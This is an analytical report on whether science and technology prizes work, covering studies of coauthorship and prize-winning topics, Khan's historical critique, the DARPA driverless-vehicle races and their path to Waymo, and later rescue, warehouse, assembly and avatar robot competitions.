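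These invented figures match the size of the effect Sigurdson found. His data covered more than 1,600 scientists, including the entrants and a comparison group. Kudymowa and colleagues report that he found entrants had about four more distinct coauthors a year than the comparison group over the ten years after the race, an increase of 31 per cent. Their coauthors were also more likely to come from other disciplines. Most of the increase did not come from working with other participants, so contacts made at the race cannot explain it.

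Entrants also published about two more papers a year than the comparison group, which published five. This 40 per cent difference is larger than the difference in coauthors, so entrants may have gained many of their new coauthors simply by publishing more.

A professor about to expand her laboratory may be more likely both to enter a race and to gain coauthors. Sigurdson tried to deal with this by comparing entrants with non-entrants whose earlier records made them look likely to enter. He also repeated the analysis without the researchers from the most successful teams. Both checks broadly supported the main result, although the size and certainty of the effect varied. Neither check could account for plans that had not yet appeared in publications.

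Sigurdson also studied the direction of research, which coauthor counts do not measure. After the race, participants wrote articles for a special issue of a scientific journal. He treated the papers they cited from before the prize was announced as the research most relevant to the race, and compared them with other robotics papers from the same period. The cited papers later gained 18 per cent more citations than the others, or 36 per cent more if only journal articles count, but the margins of error are very wide. The method is also biased because participants chose their references after the race, when they could see which ideas were becoming influential. Some of those papers would probably have gained citations anyway.

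### Scientific topics that won prizes

Statistical evidence on recognition prizes covers far more cases. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied 405 scientific prizes that committees had awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, for work on some 11,000 topics. They matched each winning topic with five others that had grown in the same way over the previous ten years on six measures, including papers, citations and newcomers. They then measured the gap that opened up after the prize as

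Δ = ln Y − ln Ỹ,

where Y is the figure for the winning topic and Ỹ the figure for its matches. For papers, Δ reached 0.335 after ten years. Since e^0.335 is about 1.40, the winning topics were producing 40 per cent more papers. Kudymowa and colleagues, who find this study more convincing than any of the work on inducement prizes, also report 37 per cent more newcomers and 33 per cent more citations.

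The matching rules out the objection that committees reward topics whose growth is already visible in the publication record. But committee members also read the papers and talk to colleagues, so they may recognise a promising topic before its growth shows up there. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks*, found signs of this among individual scientists. They compared the winners of 2,460 prizes with scientists in the same field who had published as much and received as many citations up to the year of the prize. The winners' papers started to become more original than those of the comparison group about four or five years before the prize, for instance by combining earlier work in more unusual ways. The gap peaked in the prize year and then stayed roughly constant.

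All three researchers who wrote the topic study also worked on this one, and they do not claim that the prizes caused the difference. If the same pattern holds for topics as for scientists, committees often chose topics that were about to grow quickly, which matching on past growth would not detect. Good selection therefore probably explains some of the 40 per cent. The prizes could have caused the rest, because scientists can take a public award as a sign that a topic offers good career prospects. Jin and colleagues found that extra funding did not account for the growth, but that topics grew more when the prize came with money or honoured recent work. These findings do not show how much of the growth the prizes caused.

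Even the part of the gap that prizes did cause may be largely work redirected from other topics. Many of the newcomers would otherwise have studied something else, and if they came from the matched topics, the comparison counts each move twice. Suppose two topics each produce 100 papers a year, and then work worth 17 papers moves from one to the other. The winning topic now has 117 papers and the other has 83, a gap of 41 per cent, although the total is still 200. Most newcomers probably came from outside the matched group, since there are thousands of other topics. The gap would then be a better estimate of the winning topic's gain, but the losses would be in topics that the study did not measure. That may be acceptable to a sponsor who wants to steer research, but it does not mean that prizes produce more science overall.

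### Attention taken from neighbouring work

Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018) tested whether an award harms scientists who work on subjects close to the winner's. They studied appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation that gives selected scientists generous funding with few conditions. After an appointment, other scientists' papers in the same area received fewer citations than comparable papers elsewhere. They argue that rivals left the subject to the winner and moved on to other work.

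This seems to contradict the finding that prizes draw people into a topic, possibly because an appointment pays for a scientist's future work, which may put competitors off, while most prizes honour a finished discovery that anyone can build on. The loss also depended on how well known the subject was, and in the most neglected subjects an appointment brought neighbouring papers more citations. An award may therefore shift attention within a crowded field but bring new attention to an obscure one.

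Citations measure attention, so the result does not show that anyone did less research. The winners may not have gained much either. In a 2014 study, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang found that citations to a winner's own papers rose only slightly and briefly after an appointment.

### Khan's historical case against prizes

In *Inventing Prizes*, Khan (2015) argues that supporters of prizes have misread history. They often cite the reward that the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a way to determine longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison is now credited with solving the problem, but nobody officially won the prize, and Harrison waited 47 years for compensation from another source. Spain, Venice and Holland had earlier offered large sums for a solution without success.

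Khan searched the patent records and found that Louis Daguerre never held a French patent, although economists also cite the French government's purchase of his photography patent in 1839 as an example. Daguerre obtained a lifetime pension with the help of an influential politician, and meanwhile applied for a patent in England through an agent.

She also objects that inventors can spend their time lobbying and that administrators can favour the wrong subjects. Between 1802 and 1851, a French society for encouraging industry gave 9.3 per cent of its awards by value to sugar, but only 1.2 per cent to locomotives. Prizes may also attract people whose inventions would not sell, if the best inventors can earn more by patenting and selling theirs. In 1863 a billiard-table company offered $10,000 for a substitute for ivory, but never paid the prize. John Wesley Hyatt developed a successful substitute,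 patented it and earned far more by selling it.

The French figures can be read another way. Builders of good locomotives could expect to find buyers, so a society that wanted to change what people invented had reason to spend its money on something else. This explanation is weaker for ceramics, which also had buyers but received 12.7 per cent. The worry about weak inventors matters less when winners can keep their patents, as they could at the English farm shows. Brunt and colleagues found that the Society's entries included 63 per cent of the important agricultural inventions listed by the economist Jacob Schmookler.

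Khan accepts that a prize may have drawn people to a problem even if it was never paid, but she argues that a sponsor who fails to pay makes inventors less willing to trust the next offer. Her strongest evidence undermines well-known success stories. It does not show that prizes had no effect, because nobody knows when someone would have solved the longitude problem without a prize.

According to Kudymowa and colleagues, Khan's 2020 book still lists circumstances in which prizes may help, such as drawing attention to neglected problems or certifying the quality of products that buyers cannot easily judge. For example, a farmer might have been unable to try out a reaper before buying it.

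## The US military's driverless-vehicle races, 2004 to 2007

DARPA held three races for driverless vehicles, in 2004, 2005 and 2007. The professors in Sigurdson's study who gained more coauthors than their peers had entered the second race. The races are the standard example of a contest that created an industry. People who had competed in them built Google's first self-driving cars, and that project became Waymo, whose cars now carry passengers without a driver in more than a dozen American cities. Much of the record comes from DARPA, which had to justify the prize money to Congress, so its figures are more trustworthy than its own assessments of the races.

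### Congress's goal and DARPA's rules

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The National Research Council concluded in 2002 that they could not meet this goal and advised the Department of Defense to pursue other strategies, according to the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2015). Congress had also authorised DARPA to award cash prizes, and in 2003 the agency decided to use this power for driverless vehicles. In its report to Congress on the second race, DARPA (2006) said one of its aims was to attract people who had never worked with the military.

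Congress had asked for "unmanned remotely controlled technology", which could in principle have included vehicles driven by radio. DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* of April 2003 set a harder task by banning remote driving, so each vehicle had to carry its own computers and find its own way. Two hours before the start, teams received a file with the route points, corridor widths and speed limits. A vehicle that left the corridor was out of the race. DARPA also excluded vehicles that crushed whatever lay in front of them, and promised that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup truck could get past every obstacle. Teams had to find their own funding, and only Americans could be team leaders.

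Every vehicle needed an emergency stop with two modes. In the normal mode, the vehicle's computers brought it to a halt and kept running so that it could continue afterwards. The disable mode, used if the normal mode failed or officials disqualified the vehicle, shut down the engine. Officials could trigger either mode by radio, using equipment that DARPA supplied to all the teams, and anyone standing beside the vehicle could trigger the disable mode by hand. Stopping reliably was a condition of entry, and doing it better didn't improve a team's ranking. Some teams still took it very seriously. One Texan entrant's *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* describes a purely mechanical emergency stop that worked even if all the software had failed.

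DARPA had more applicants in 2004 than it could handle. It cut the field to about 25 teams that had submitted early papers on their vehicles' design, and The Register (2004) reported complaints that this favoured well-funded and well-publicised teams. For 2005, DARPA chose by performance. Its staff watched 136 five-minute videos, then visited 118 teams and had each vehicle drive three times around a 200-metre course with obstacles. They invited 43 teams to eight days of trials at a California speedway and picked 23 for the race. Scores at every stage correlated with results in the desert, so even a short video helped screen entrants.

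### The results

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets on a former air base, with traffic |
| Purse | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $3.5 million, shared among the first three |
| Applications | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None; the best vehicle covered about 7 miles | Five, of which four met the ten-hour limit | Six, of which three met the six-hour limit |

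In the 2004 race, one vehicle hit a fence and another reversed when it encountered sagebrush. Carnegie Mellon University's entry got furthest, until it took a hairpin bend too fast. Nineteen months later, Stanford University's car Stanley won the second race in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm. The fifth finisher was TerraMax, a huge truck made by the military manufacturer Oshkosh. Officials stopped the truck at sunset and restarted it at dawn.

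The two desert courses were different, so the distances are an imperfect measure of progress. Stanford's test records are better evidence. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) reports that in December 2004 the team's car drove about one mile, on average, before a person had to intervene. The average was 20 miles the following July, and nobody had to intervene in the last 418 miles before the qualifying trials.

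The 2007 race, called the Urban Challenge, took place among 30 cars driven by professionals. Vehicles had to merge, park, and wait their turn at junctions, and teams learned the order of their checkpoints only five minutes before the start. Officials ranked the vehicles on time and on how well they obeyed California's traffic rules. Carnegie Mellon's Boss came first and Stanford's Junior second. Cornell's and MIT's vehicles collided at low speed, but both finished. According to The Register's *Carnegie Mellon wins the robotic Urban Challenge* (2007), these two and the University of Pennsylvania's vehicle finished outside the time limit, which DARPA's accounts of six successful finishers omit.

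The day after the failed 2004 race, DARPA announced another. It later doubled the prize money and received 84 per cent more applications than for the first race. Only 35 came from returning teams, so about two-thirds of the original applicants had dropped out and 160 new teams had applied. The larger prize and the press coverage may each have contributed to the increase. In 2007 the prize money rose again but applications fell by more than half, probably because city driving demanded so much more of a team.

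DARPA says the 43 semi-finalist teams of 2005 had more than 1,000 members. It did not report how many were new to robotics. Some certainly were not, because Carnegie Mellon had been building driverless vehicles since the 1980s.

### What the races cost

DARPA spent about $7.8 million running the 2005 race, nearly four times the prize money. The expenses included site visits, environmental surveys, a radio network across 500 square miles, and 30 pickup trucks to follow the robots. About 100 government employees also worked on the event, and DARPA did not mention their pay in its list of expenses.

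Leverage is much lower when these costs are included. Schroeder's estimate that teams in the first race spent 50 times the purse implies total spending of $50 million. If teams spent the same amount in 2005, when the purse had doubled to $2 million, they spent 25 times the purse. But DARPA's full outlay was $9.8 million, so each dollar it spent would have brought in only about $5 from others.

The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, was partly a grant programme. The Future of Things reports that 11 groups each received up to $1 million from DARPA to develop their vehicles. The grants could have totalled $11 million, three times the prize money, so the race's results are weak evidence that prizes work on their own. For a while the race had no cash prize because DARPA's authority to pay one had expired. According to New Atlas, the agency planned to award trophies until a senior Pentagon official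 approved the money. DARPA evidently thought that teams would compete for a trophy, as English inventors had competed for medals.

### How the task shaped the technology

DARPA promised that a pickup truck could complete the course, which told teams that exotic vehicles would not help them. Stanford's team therefore used an ordinary Volkswagen and, as Thrun and colleagues put it, decided to treat driving "as a software problem". DARPA later agreed, calling the 2005 contest "in large measure a software race".

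Stanley scanned the ground with five lasers on its roof. Its software compared the heights of nearby points and marked an obstacle where the difference exceeded a set amount, such as 15 centimetres. On bumpy roads, errors in the software's estimate of the car's tilt could create obstacles where there were none. The lasers hit the ground up to 30 metres ahead, and at that distance an error of 0.3 degrees moves a point up or down by about 16 centimetres. In the team's test data, the software marked 12.6 per cent of drivable ground as obstacles.

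Thrun and colleagues noticed that the error grew with the time between two measurements. They changed the software to require stronger evidence of an obstacle when the measurements were further apart, and used machine learning to set the thresholds. To train it, a person drove the car over clear ground, and the software treated everything the car had passed over as drivable. The error rate on separate test data fell from 12.6 to 0.002 per cent.

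The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was enough to drive safely at up to 25 miles an hour, but the team estimated that the car would need to reach 35. A camera could see further, but a road's appearance changes with light, dust and surface. So Stanley's software took a patch of ground that the lasers had just found to be clear, learned its colours, and looked for the same colours up to 70 metres away. It relearned them as the car moved, and could adjust from tarmac to grass in under a second. When it could not find a clear road for 40 metres ahead, the car slowed to 25 miles an hour.

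Thrun and colleagues estimate that Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes without its camera, possibly longer than Sandstorm took, so the learned vision accounted for roughly the whole winning margin. Stanford developed the vision system because DARPA ranked vehicles by time, and the team also attributes many of its other advances to the need for speed.

Teams had little reason to work on anything DARPA left out. When one robot caught up with another in the desert, officials paused the slower one, so no vehicle had to deal with a moving obstacle. Stanley could not drive in traffic and could not tell tall grass from rocks. Two years later the task included traffic, and Stanford gave Junior sensors that faced in every direction. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) points out that DARPA still made navigation easier by supplying closely spaced points along the route. The vehicles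 never had to cope with recently rebuilt or dug-up roads. Thrun, reviewing both races in *Toward Robotic Cars*, judged the systems "still far too unreliable for practical use". Berger and Rumpe (2014), in *Autonomous Driving*, surveyed five years of later research by the Urban Challenge finalists and called for more work, especially on software engineering, before cars could drive safely in towns.

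The most influential piece of hardware came from a team that placed twelfth in the 2005 race, where its vehicle covered only 26 miles. David and Bruce Hall, who ran the stereo and home-theatre equipment maker Velodyne Acoustics, had entered as Team DAD (Digital Audio Drive). Route Fifty's *Engines of change* (2007) reports that they found serious shortcomings in the available laser scanners while working on their vehicle. David Hall built a scanner with 64 lasers that spun to cover a full circle. By Velodyne's own account, he stopped racing to sell the sensor, and five of the six vehicles that finished in 2007 carried it. Velodyne also supplied the sensor for Google's first self-driving prototype.

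The Halls' reward for inventing a spinning laser scanner came from rival teams, who became their first customers for it, rather than from the prize money. The invention is one of the contest's better-supported effects, because an audio company had no obvious reason to study laser scanners before it entered a robot race. However, the contest may only have sped up the invention, since other firms already sold laser scanners and one of them could have made a spinning version once enough engineers wanted driverless vehicles to handle traffic.

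### From the races to Google and the carmakers

The races redirected the work of Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team. He ran Stanford's AI programme in March 2004 and, according to *Say Hello to Stanley*, a profile of him and his car, had never considered building a self-driving vehicle until he saw every entrant fail in that month's race.

In 2009 Larry Page, one of Google's founders, asked Thrun to build a driverless car for public roads. *From DARPA to Google*, a page by the electronics distributor Arrow, says Thrun first replied that it was impossible, then changed his mind when Page asked for a technical reason. If the story is accurate, winning a race had not convinced Thrun that such a car was possible, and what mattered was that Page, who had money, believed it was.

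Page told Thrun to recruit a dream team. New Equipment Digest reports that his first hires had all taken part in the Urban Challenge. They included Mike Montemerlo from Thrun's own team, Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon's, and Anthony Levandowski, who had built a driverless motorcycle for the desert races. By October 2010 the group had about 15 members, and Carnegie Mellon University (2010) counted eight with past or present ties to the university.

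Several of them later started companies. Urmson co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, and Levandowski co-founded Otto, a truck company that Uber bought in 2016. Other veterans of the races founded companies without ever working for Google. Kyle Vogt, who helped build a self-driving pickup for the 2004 race as an MIT student, co-founded the robotaxi company Cruise. According to Shift Magazine (2019), the founders of Marble, which made delivery robots, and Vantage Robotics, which made camera drones, also came from teams in the races.

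Carmakers were involved from the start, but most of their money came much later. Volkswagen's research laboratory worked on Stanley, and General Motors was the lead corporate sponsor of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team. General Motors filed for bankruptcy protection in 2009, and the whole American car industry cut its research. General Motors bought Cruise in 2016. Later deals included Ford's $1 billion investment in the start-up Argo AI in 2017 and Aurora's partnerships with Volkswagen and Hyundai in January 2018 (Fortune, 2018). Argo closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

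Waymo is still growing. In September 2026 it began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The following month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives state figures of 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. The technology works at that scale, but nearly half the miles Waymo's cars drive in California are without a passenger, so the business still has a lot of waste to remove.

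### What might have happened without the races

Engineers in the field often give the races full credit. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) credits them with launching driverless-car research "as we know it", and *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* attributes today's commercial efforts to the success of the Urban Challenge. But on the tenth anniversary of the first race, DARPA (2014) acknowledged that the effects were not easy to quantify.

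Researchers were working on driverless vehicles before the races. In 1995 Navlab 5, a Carnegie Mellon car, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego with a computer steering for about 98 per cent of the way while researchers worked the pedals. The same year Ernst Dickmanns and his group in Munich took a Mercedes to Denmark and back, with computers controlling the steering, brakes and accelerator for most of the journey. His work was part of Prometheus, a large research programme that European carmakers and governments ran from 1987 to 1995. Stanford's team built directly on this earlier research. Thrun and colleagues cite work by Dickmanns and by Dean Pomerleau, who worked on Navlab, as a precursor to their road-finding method, and compare their use of a human driver to label the ground with Pomerleau's work.

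But neither project led to a driverless service. Their cars had someone on board who could take over, so a car that failed every 50 miles could still look impressive. DARPA took people out of the vehicle, which forced teams to work on reliability, because such a car could not finish a 132-mile race unsupervised. A well-designed grant programme could also have required reliability, but the earlier ones apparently did not.

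Europe is an imperfect comparison, because its researchers had no race of their own but some of them worked on DARPA's. VisLab, a laboratory in Parma, helped to build TerraMax's vision system for those races. In 2010 it sent four automated vans on a drive of more than 13,000 kilometres to Shanghai. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) notes that each van carried engineers, and that for most of the journey one van led and the others followed it. The drive looks like a continuation of the older, supervised style of research.

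Even without the races, most of the people Google hired would probably have been roboticists. Montemerlo, for example, had finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2003, before the first race. Google could still have recruited from Carnegie Mellon, but it would have found it harder to tell who could make a complete vehicle work. Thrun might not have been available to lead the project, because he would have had no reason to leave his other research.

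Google's money may have mattered as much as the races. American carmakers were cutting their research by 2009, so some of the teams' experience might have gone to waste without Google. But Google would have had much less to buy if the races hadn't happened. The two causes probably depended on each other, so it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the credit.

Later technical advances weaken the claim further. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* gives a major role to graphics processors, which made it practical to train and run large neural networks. NVIDIA sells these processors, but few researchers would dispute the point. Sensors also had to become cheaper. Velodyne's 64-laser unit cost about $75,000, more than most cars. In 2017 Waymo's chief executive said that Waymo had cut the cost by over 90 per cent by making its own sensors.

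The value of Google's early start depends on what was limiting progress in the field. Suppose that without the races Google's project would have begun three years later, in 2012. If progress depended mainly on driving experience, Waymo would now be about where it was in 2023. If it depended mainly on processors and neural networks, which improved for reasons unrelated to the races, the later project could have caught up quickly and might now be only a few months behind. The carmakers' investments are another reason to be cautious about crediting the races. Most came about a decade after the Urban Challenge, when Google had been testing cars for years, so fear of Google is a more likely motive than memories of the race.

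On this evidence, driverless taxis would probably have come without the races, but perhaps a few years later. The evidence that the races changed people's careers is stronger. Thrun changed subject, the Halls changed industry, and Google's first recruits all came from the Urban Challenge.

### The missed military goal

DARPA held the races to help soldiers by developing machines that could take over jobs such as driving supply convoys. About half of the American soldiers killed in Iraq up to August 2007 had died in attacks on vehicles, according to Route Fifty's *Drive time* (2007). Some of the technology reached military projects. Oshkosh adapted its race system to an army cargo truck, demonstrated it in January 2006, and later developed a driverless TerraMax for the Marine Corps. TORC Robotics, whose engineers had helped build one of the 2007 finishers, also worked on Marine Corps vehicles.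 Even so, the armed forces fell far short of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

Blaming the races for the missed 2015 goal would be unfair. The National Research Council had called the goal unachievable before DARPA announced the first race. A prize can produce a prototype, but the military would still have had to buy thousands of vehicles, and the law capped DARPA's prizes at $10 million a year. Civilian technology was not ready by 2015 either. Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020.

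After that, civilian driverless vehicles moved ahead of military ones, partly because their task is easier. City streets have lanes and traffic rules, a company can map them in advance and choose where to operate, and a taxi that can't handle a situation can usually pull over and wait. An army truck may have to cross unmapped ground, and if it stops during an ambush it becomes a target. DARPA had chosen the 2005 route to resemble a military supply mission, but Stanford's team had already written in its technical paper that it hoped to make ordinary driving safer. DARPA could decide what the teams worked on until race day but had little influence over how they used that work afterwards.

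## Rescue, warehouse and drone competitions since 2012

In 2012 DARPA turned from driverless vehicles to robots that could work in a disaster. The year before, an accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had left buildings too radioactive for people to work in safely. DARPA wanted machines that could drive a vehicle, open doors, climb stairs and use tools made for human hands. Its Robotics Challenge ended in June 2015 with a final in California.

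### Humanoids in a mock disaster

The final had $3.5 million in prizes, but DARPA committed far more money before it. AFCEA's *Boston Dynamics to Build Humanoid Robots for DARPA* reports a $10,882,438 contract for a set of identical humanoids, which DARPA gave to teams that were good at software but had no robot. DARPA chose those teams through a simulated contest in June 2013. It paid the Open Source Robotics Foundation to build the simulator, and added a half-second delay to mimic poor communications at a disaster site (DARPA, 2013). Seven teams then received the Boston Dynamics robot, Atlas, and DARPA approved the designs of six others that were building their own (DARPA, 2013). After trials in Florida that December, the agency had another $8 million to divide among the best teams, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. The prizes therefore made up at most a sixth of the programme's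 cost, before counting the simulator, earlier grants and the events.

At the trials, robots had power cords, safety lines and up to half an hour for each task. In the final, they had one hour for all eight tasks. DARPA's *Upgraded Atlas Robot to Go Wireless as the Stakes Are Raised* (2015) said that robots would run on batteries, the agency would deliberately disrupt communications, and a robot that fell and could not recover would be out. DARPA later relaxed the rule on falls. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* reports that teams could lift a fallen robot in return for a ten-minute penalty, and nearly every team whose robot fell did so.

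The tasks had become easier since DARPA first described them in 2012. Robots climbed four stairs instead of a ladder and cut a small hole in a wall instead of breaking through it. A surprise task replaced reconnecting a hose, and on one day it was to move a plug held in place by magnets.

In the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, each task was worth one point, and time broke ties. Of the 23 teams, three scored all eight points (Pellerin, *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*, 2015). The South Korean university KAIST won the $2 million first prize with its robot DRC-Hubo. The robot took 44 minutes, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015). The Florida research institute IHMC came second with an Atlas robot, and Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, the only robot that got up from a fall without help, came third.

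IEEE Spectrum attributes KAIST's win largely to DRC-Hubo's ability to kneel and roll on wheels when it did not need to walk. The course suited this design. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' accounts of their runs in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* and found that machines combining legs with wheels or tracks did well on flat floors with light debris. The rules let teams choose between clearing a path through debris and crossing tilted cinder blocks, and the wheeled robots, including DRC-Hubo, avoided the blocks. The result is therefore poor evidence about which machine would cope best with real rubble.

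Small differences from practice conditions caused many failures. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and a Japanese robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by four centimetres. Operators on all of the top six teams made serious errors. No robot held a stair rail or put a hand on a wall to steady itself, even though this would have made the task physically easier, because the control software handled extra points of contact badly.

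Atkeson and colleagues concluded that no robot in the contest could have coped with a site like Fukushima, so in 2015 it had produced nothing that rescue services could buy for such a disaster. They also judged that, of the teams that tried every task, only two would have got through both days without people rescuing their robots. One of the two was their own team, so that judgment deserves some suspicion, but their harsher conclusion about all the robots also counts against their own.

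Popular Science compared the final of DARPA's humanoid contest with the agency's failed 2004 desert race. DARPA followed that race with a harder one but never repeated the humanoid contest. Atkeson and colleagues expected dramatic improvement if it did. They might have received funding for a repeat, but the record of the driving races gives their prediction some support. A weakness of the comparison is that Stanford's driving team started with a Volkswagen that already worked, while the Atlas robot on Atkeson's team ran for hours, or at most days, between hardware failures, and the team could not repair it. If DARPA had held a second contest a year later, many teams would still have been waiting for parts.

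### What became of the rescue teams

Schaft, a company that came out of a University of Tokyo robotics laboratory, scored highest at the 2013 trials, with 27 points out of 32 (DARPA, 2013). Google had bought the company months earlier, and Schaft then turned down DARPA's development money. IEEE Spectrum reported rumours that Google did not want ties to the US military. Schaft's decision freed funds for two other teams and let KAIST, which paid its own way, onto the list of finalists (DARPA, *Field of Competitors Expands for DRC Finals*, 2014). KAIST had scored just 8 points at the trials but went on to win the final. Google's purchase thus helped the team reach the final, although KAIST could also have tried to qualify later, as new teams did.

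Schaft withdrew before the final. In 2017 Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed to sell Schaft and Boston Dynamics to the Japanese company SoftBank, but only the Boston Dynamics sale went through. VentureBeat says SoftBank went back on its offer, while Engadget's *Google is shutting down its SCHAFT robotics unit* (2018) cites a report that one or more Schaft employees refused to move. Alphabet found no other buyer and closed the unit in 2018. MIT Technology Review blames an overambitious robotics project that lost direction after the executive in charge left. Google had hired the best people after the driverless races and given them one product to build, but Schaft, the best team in this contest, never brought a robot to market under Google's ownership.

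Other teams lasted longer. KAIST won in 2015 with Rainbow, the university spin-off that built DRC-Hubo, and at the end of 2024 Samsung announced that it would become Rainbow's largest shareholder. Jerry Pratt, who led IHMC's team, became the founding chief technology officer of the humanoid company Figure and later started his own company, Persona, according to Contrary Research, which writes for investors. Pratt said in 2015 that the contest might bring humanoids into use a decade sooner. His career is weak evidence for that claim, because he spent 20 years at IHMC and was already working on walking robots before the contest. Figure was also founded seven years after the final, by which time electric motors and machine learning had changed how engineers build humanoids.

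The driverless races may even have slowed rescue robotics by drawing skilled people away from it. Atkeson and colleagues observed that many teams were strong in hardware and control but weak in perception, and that driverless-car companies were hiring any student with perception skills. Counting the people who work on driverless cars would miss any such loss to rescue robotics.

### Searching underground

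DARPA's next rescue contest, the Subterranean Challenge, moved away from humanoid robots. From 2018 to 2021, teams sent groups of robots into mines, tunnels and caves to find objects such as backpacks, phones and heated dummies representing survivors. A team earned a point for each object it identified and located to within five metres. This rule left teams free to use legs, wheels, tracks or propellers, and most used several. One person could supervise the robots, but rock blocked most radio signals, so the robots had to explore largely by themselves.

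The final took place in a former limestone mine in Kentucky, where DARPA had hidden 40 objects. CERBERUS, a team of European and American laboratories, found 23, as did a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. CERBERUS won the $2 million first prize because it scored its last point earlier. DARPA also ran a contest in simulation with separate prizes and paid some teams to develop their robots.

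The customers were mostly industrial companies. Emesent, which CSIRO researchers founded in 2018 and which took part in the contest, sells laser-mapping equipment for drones to mining companies. ANYbotics sells the four-legged robots that CERBERUS used for inspecting industrial plants. Both companies existed before the final and had commercial reasons to improve their machines, so the contest probably gave them a hard test and some publicity, but not their customers.

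Rescue services have adopted some robots, but these are hard to trace to either contest. New York's fire department bought two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots in 2022 and sent one into a collapsed car park the next year. Several Subterranean teams had used Spot as customers, but Boston Dynamics had developed it separately and was selling it to companies for site inspections. A fire department rarely has a collapsed building to search, so it can seldom justify paying for a new kind of machine. It can more easily justify buying one that has already become reliable through use in factories and mines.

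### Picking and assembling

Amazon ran contests from 2015 to 2017 in which robots took household goods from shelves or boxes and put them where an order required. The prizes were small ($20,000 for first place in 2015), but Amazon was also the most likely customer for a good solution. In *Robots Assembling Machines*, von Drigalski, Schlette and colleagues (2019) complain that the contest became mostly a test of recognising objects, because robots could lift the great majority of them by suction. They see this as a missed chance to improve robot hands.

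Amazon had less reason to be disappointed, because suction cups are cheap and it doesn't matter in a warehouse how a robot lifts a box of crayons. Sparrow, the picking robot Amazon presented in 2022, also used suction. Amazon may have learned from the contest which part of the problem needed work, but it had bought a warehouse-robot company in 2012 and would have kept automating anyway.

In the assembly contest at the 2018 World Robot Summit in Tokyo, sixteen teams had to build a belt drive from standard industrial parts. Suction could not solve this task, which involved tight fits, small screws and a rubber belt that the robot had to stretch. Teams also had to sort parts into trays, fit parts onto a board, and build a version of the drive with new parts. They learned the new parts' specifications the day before and received the parts two hours before their run. The organisers wanted to reward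 systems that could adapt to a new product within a day.

Only one team, FA.COM, completed a belt drive. The team needed 50 minutes and seven restarts, but finished in under 20 minutes the next day. Unskilled people need six to eight minutes. FA.COM built a conventional factory cell, mostly from off-the-shelf equipment, and estimated its effort at six person-months. The University of Southern Denmark's team, which won overall, put in about 80 person-months and combined factory methods with its own simulation software and 3D-printed tools. Von Drigalski and colleagues, who include members of six competing teams, say the success of standard equipment calls into question whether such a contest can produce radical advances.

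Nine teams replied to a survey. The eight that broke down their effort spent an average of 49 per cent of it on the parts board, where teams earned most of their points, and 5 per cent on the surprise parts. Most teams handled the surprise parts by reprogramming some movements on the day. The teams responded sensibly to the scoring rule, which let them do well without solving the problem that interested the organisers most. A second chance at each of the other tasks also favoured fixed, hand-taught movements.

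The entrants said they had learned how far their systems were from the reliability a factory needs. They mentioned recovering from errors and the excessive work of connecting cameras, grippers and software that each worked on their own. All nine teams hoped to keep using what they had built. Yet von Drigalski and colleagues knew of only one team that had published an article about its system, and they warn that such knowledge often disappears when students leave. One gripper became a commercial product. The Danish team suggested repeating the same tasks in a second contest to measure progress.

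### A contest in being elsewhere

From 2018 to 2022, XPRIZE ran a $10 million contest, sponsored by the Japanese airline ANA, for robots that would let a person feel present in a distant place. Under its most unusual rule, judges controlled the robots after less than an hour's training, so a team could not win by having an expert operator. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (Hauser, Watson and colleagues, 2024) reports the contest's faults in unusual detail, even though its writers include competitors, judges and organisers, some of whom won money.

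At the semi-finals, a judge operated the robot to do a puzzle, hold a business meeting and visit a museum with another judge. Two-thirds of the points for these tasks came from the judges' impressions. Nearly all teams did well on conversation, so XPRIZE concluded that it could no longer use conversation to separate them. For the final it built a 40-metre course representing the surface of another planet, with ten tasks in a fixed order, such as choosing a heavy canister and using a drill. Judges' impressions supplied a third of the points, and failing one task ended the run.

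The change reordered the rankings. The Italian iCub team fell from second to fourteenth after its walking robot collided with something and broke, while the French company Pollen Robotics rose from twelfth to second with a wheeled robot made largely from common parts. Four of the 17 finalists completed the course. NimbRo, from the University of Bonn, won in 5 minutes and 50 seconds. Hauser and colleagues estimate that a person physically present on the course would have needed one or two minutes.

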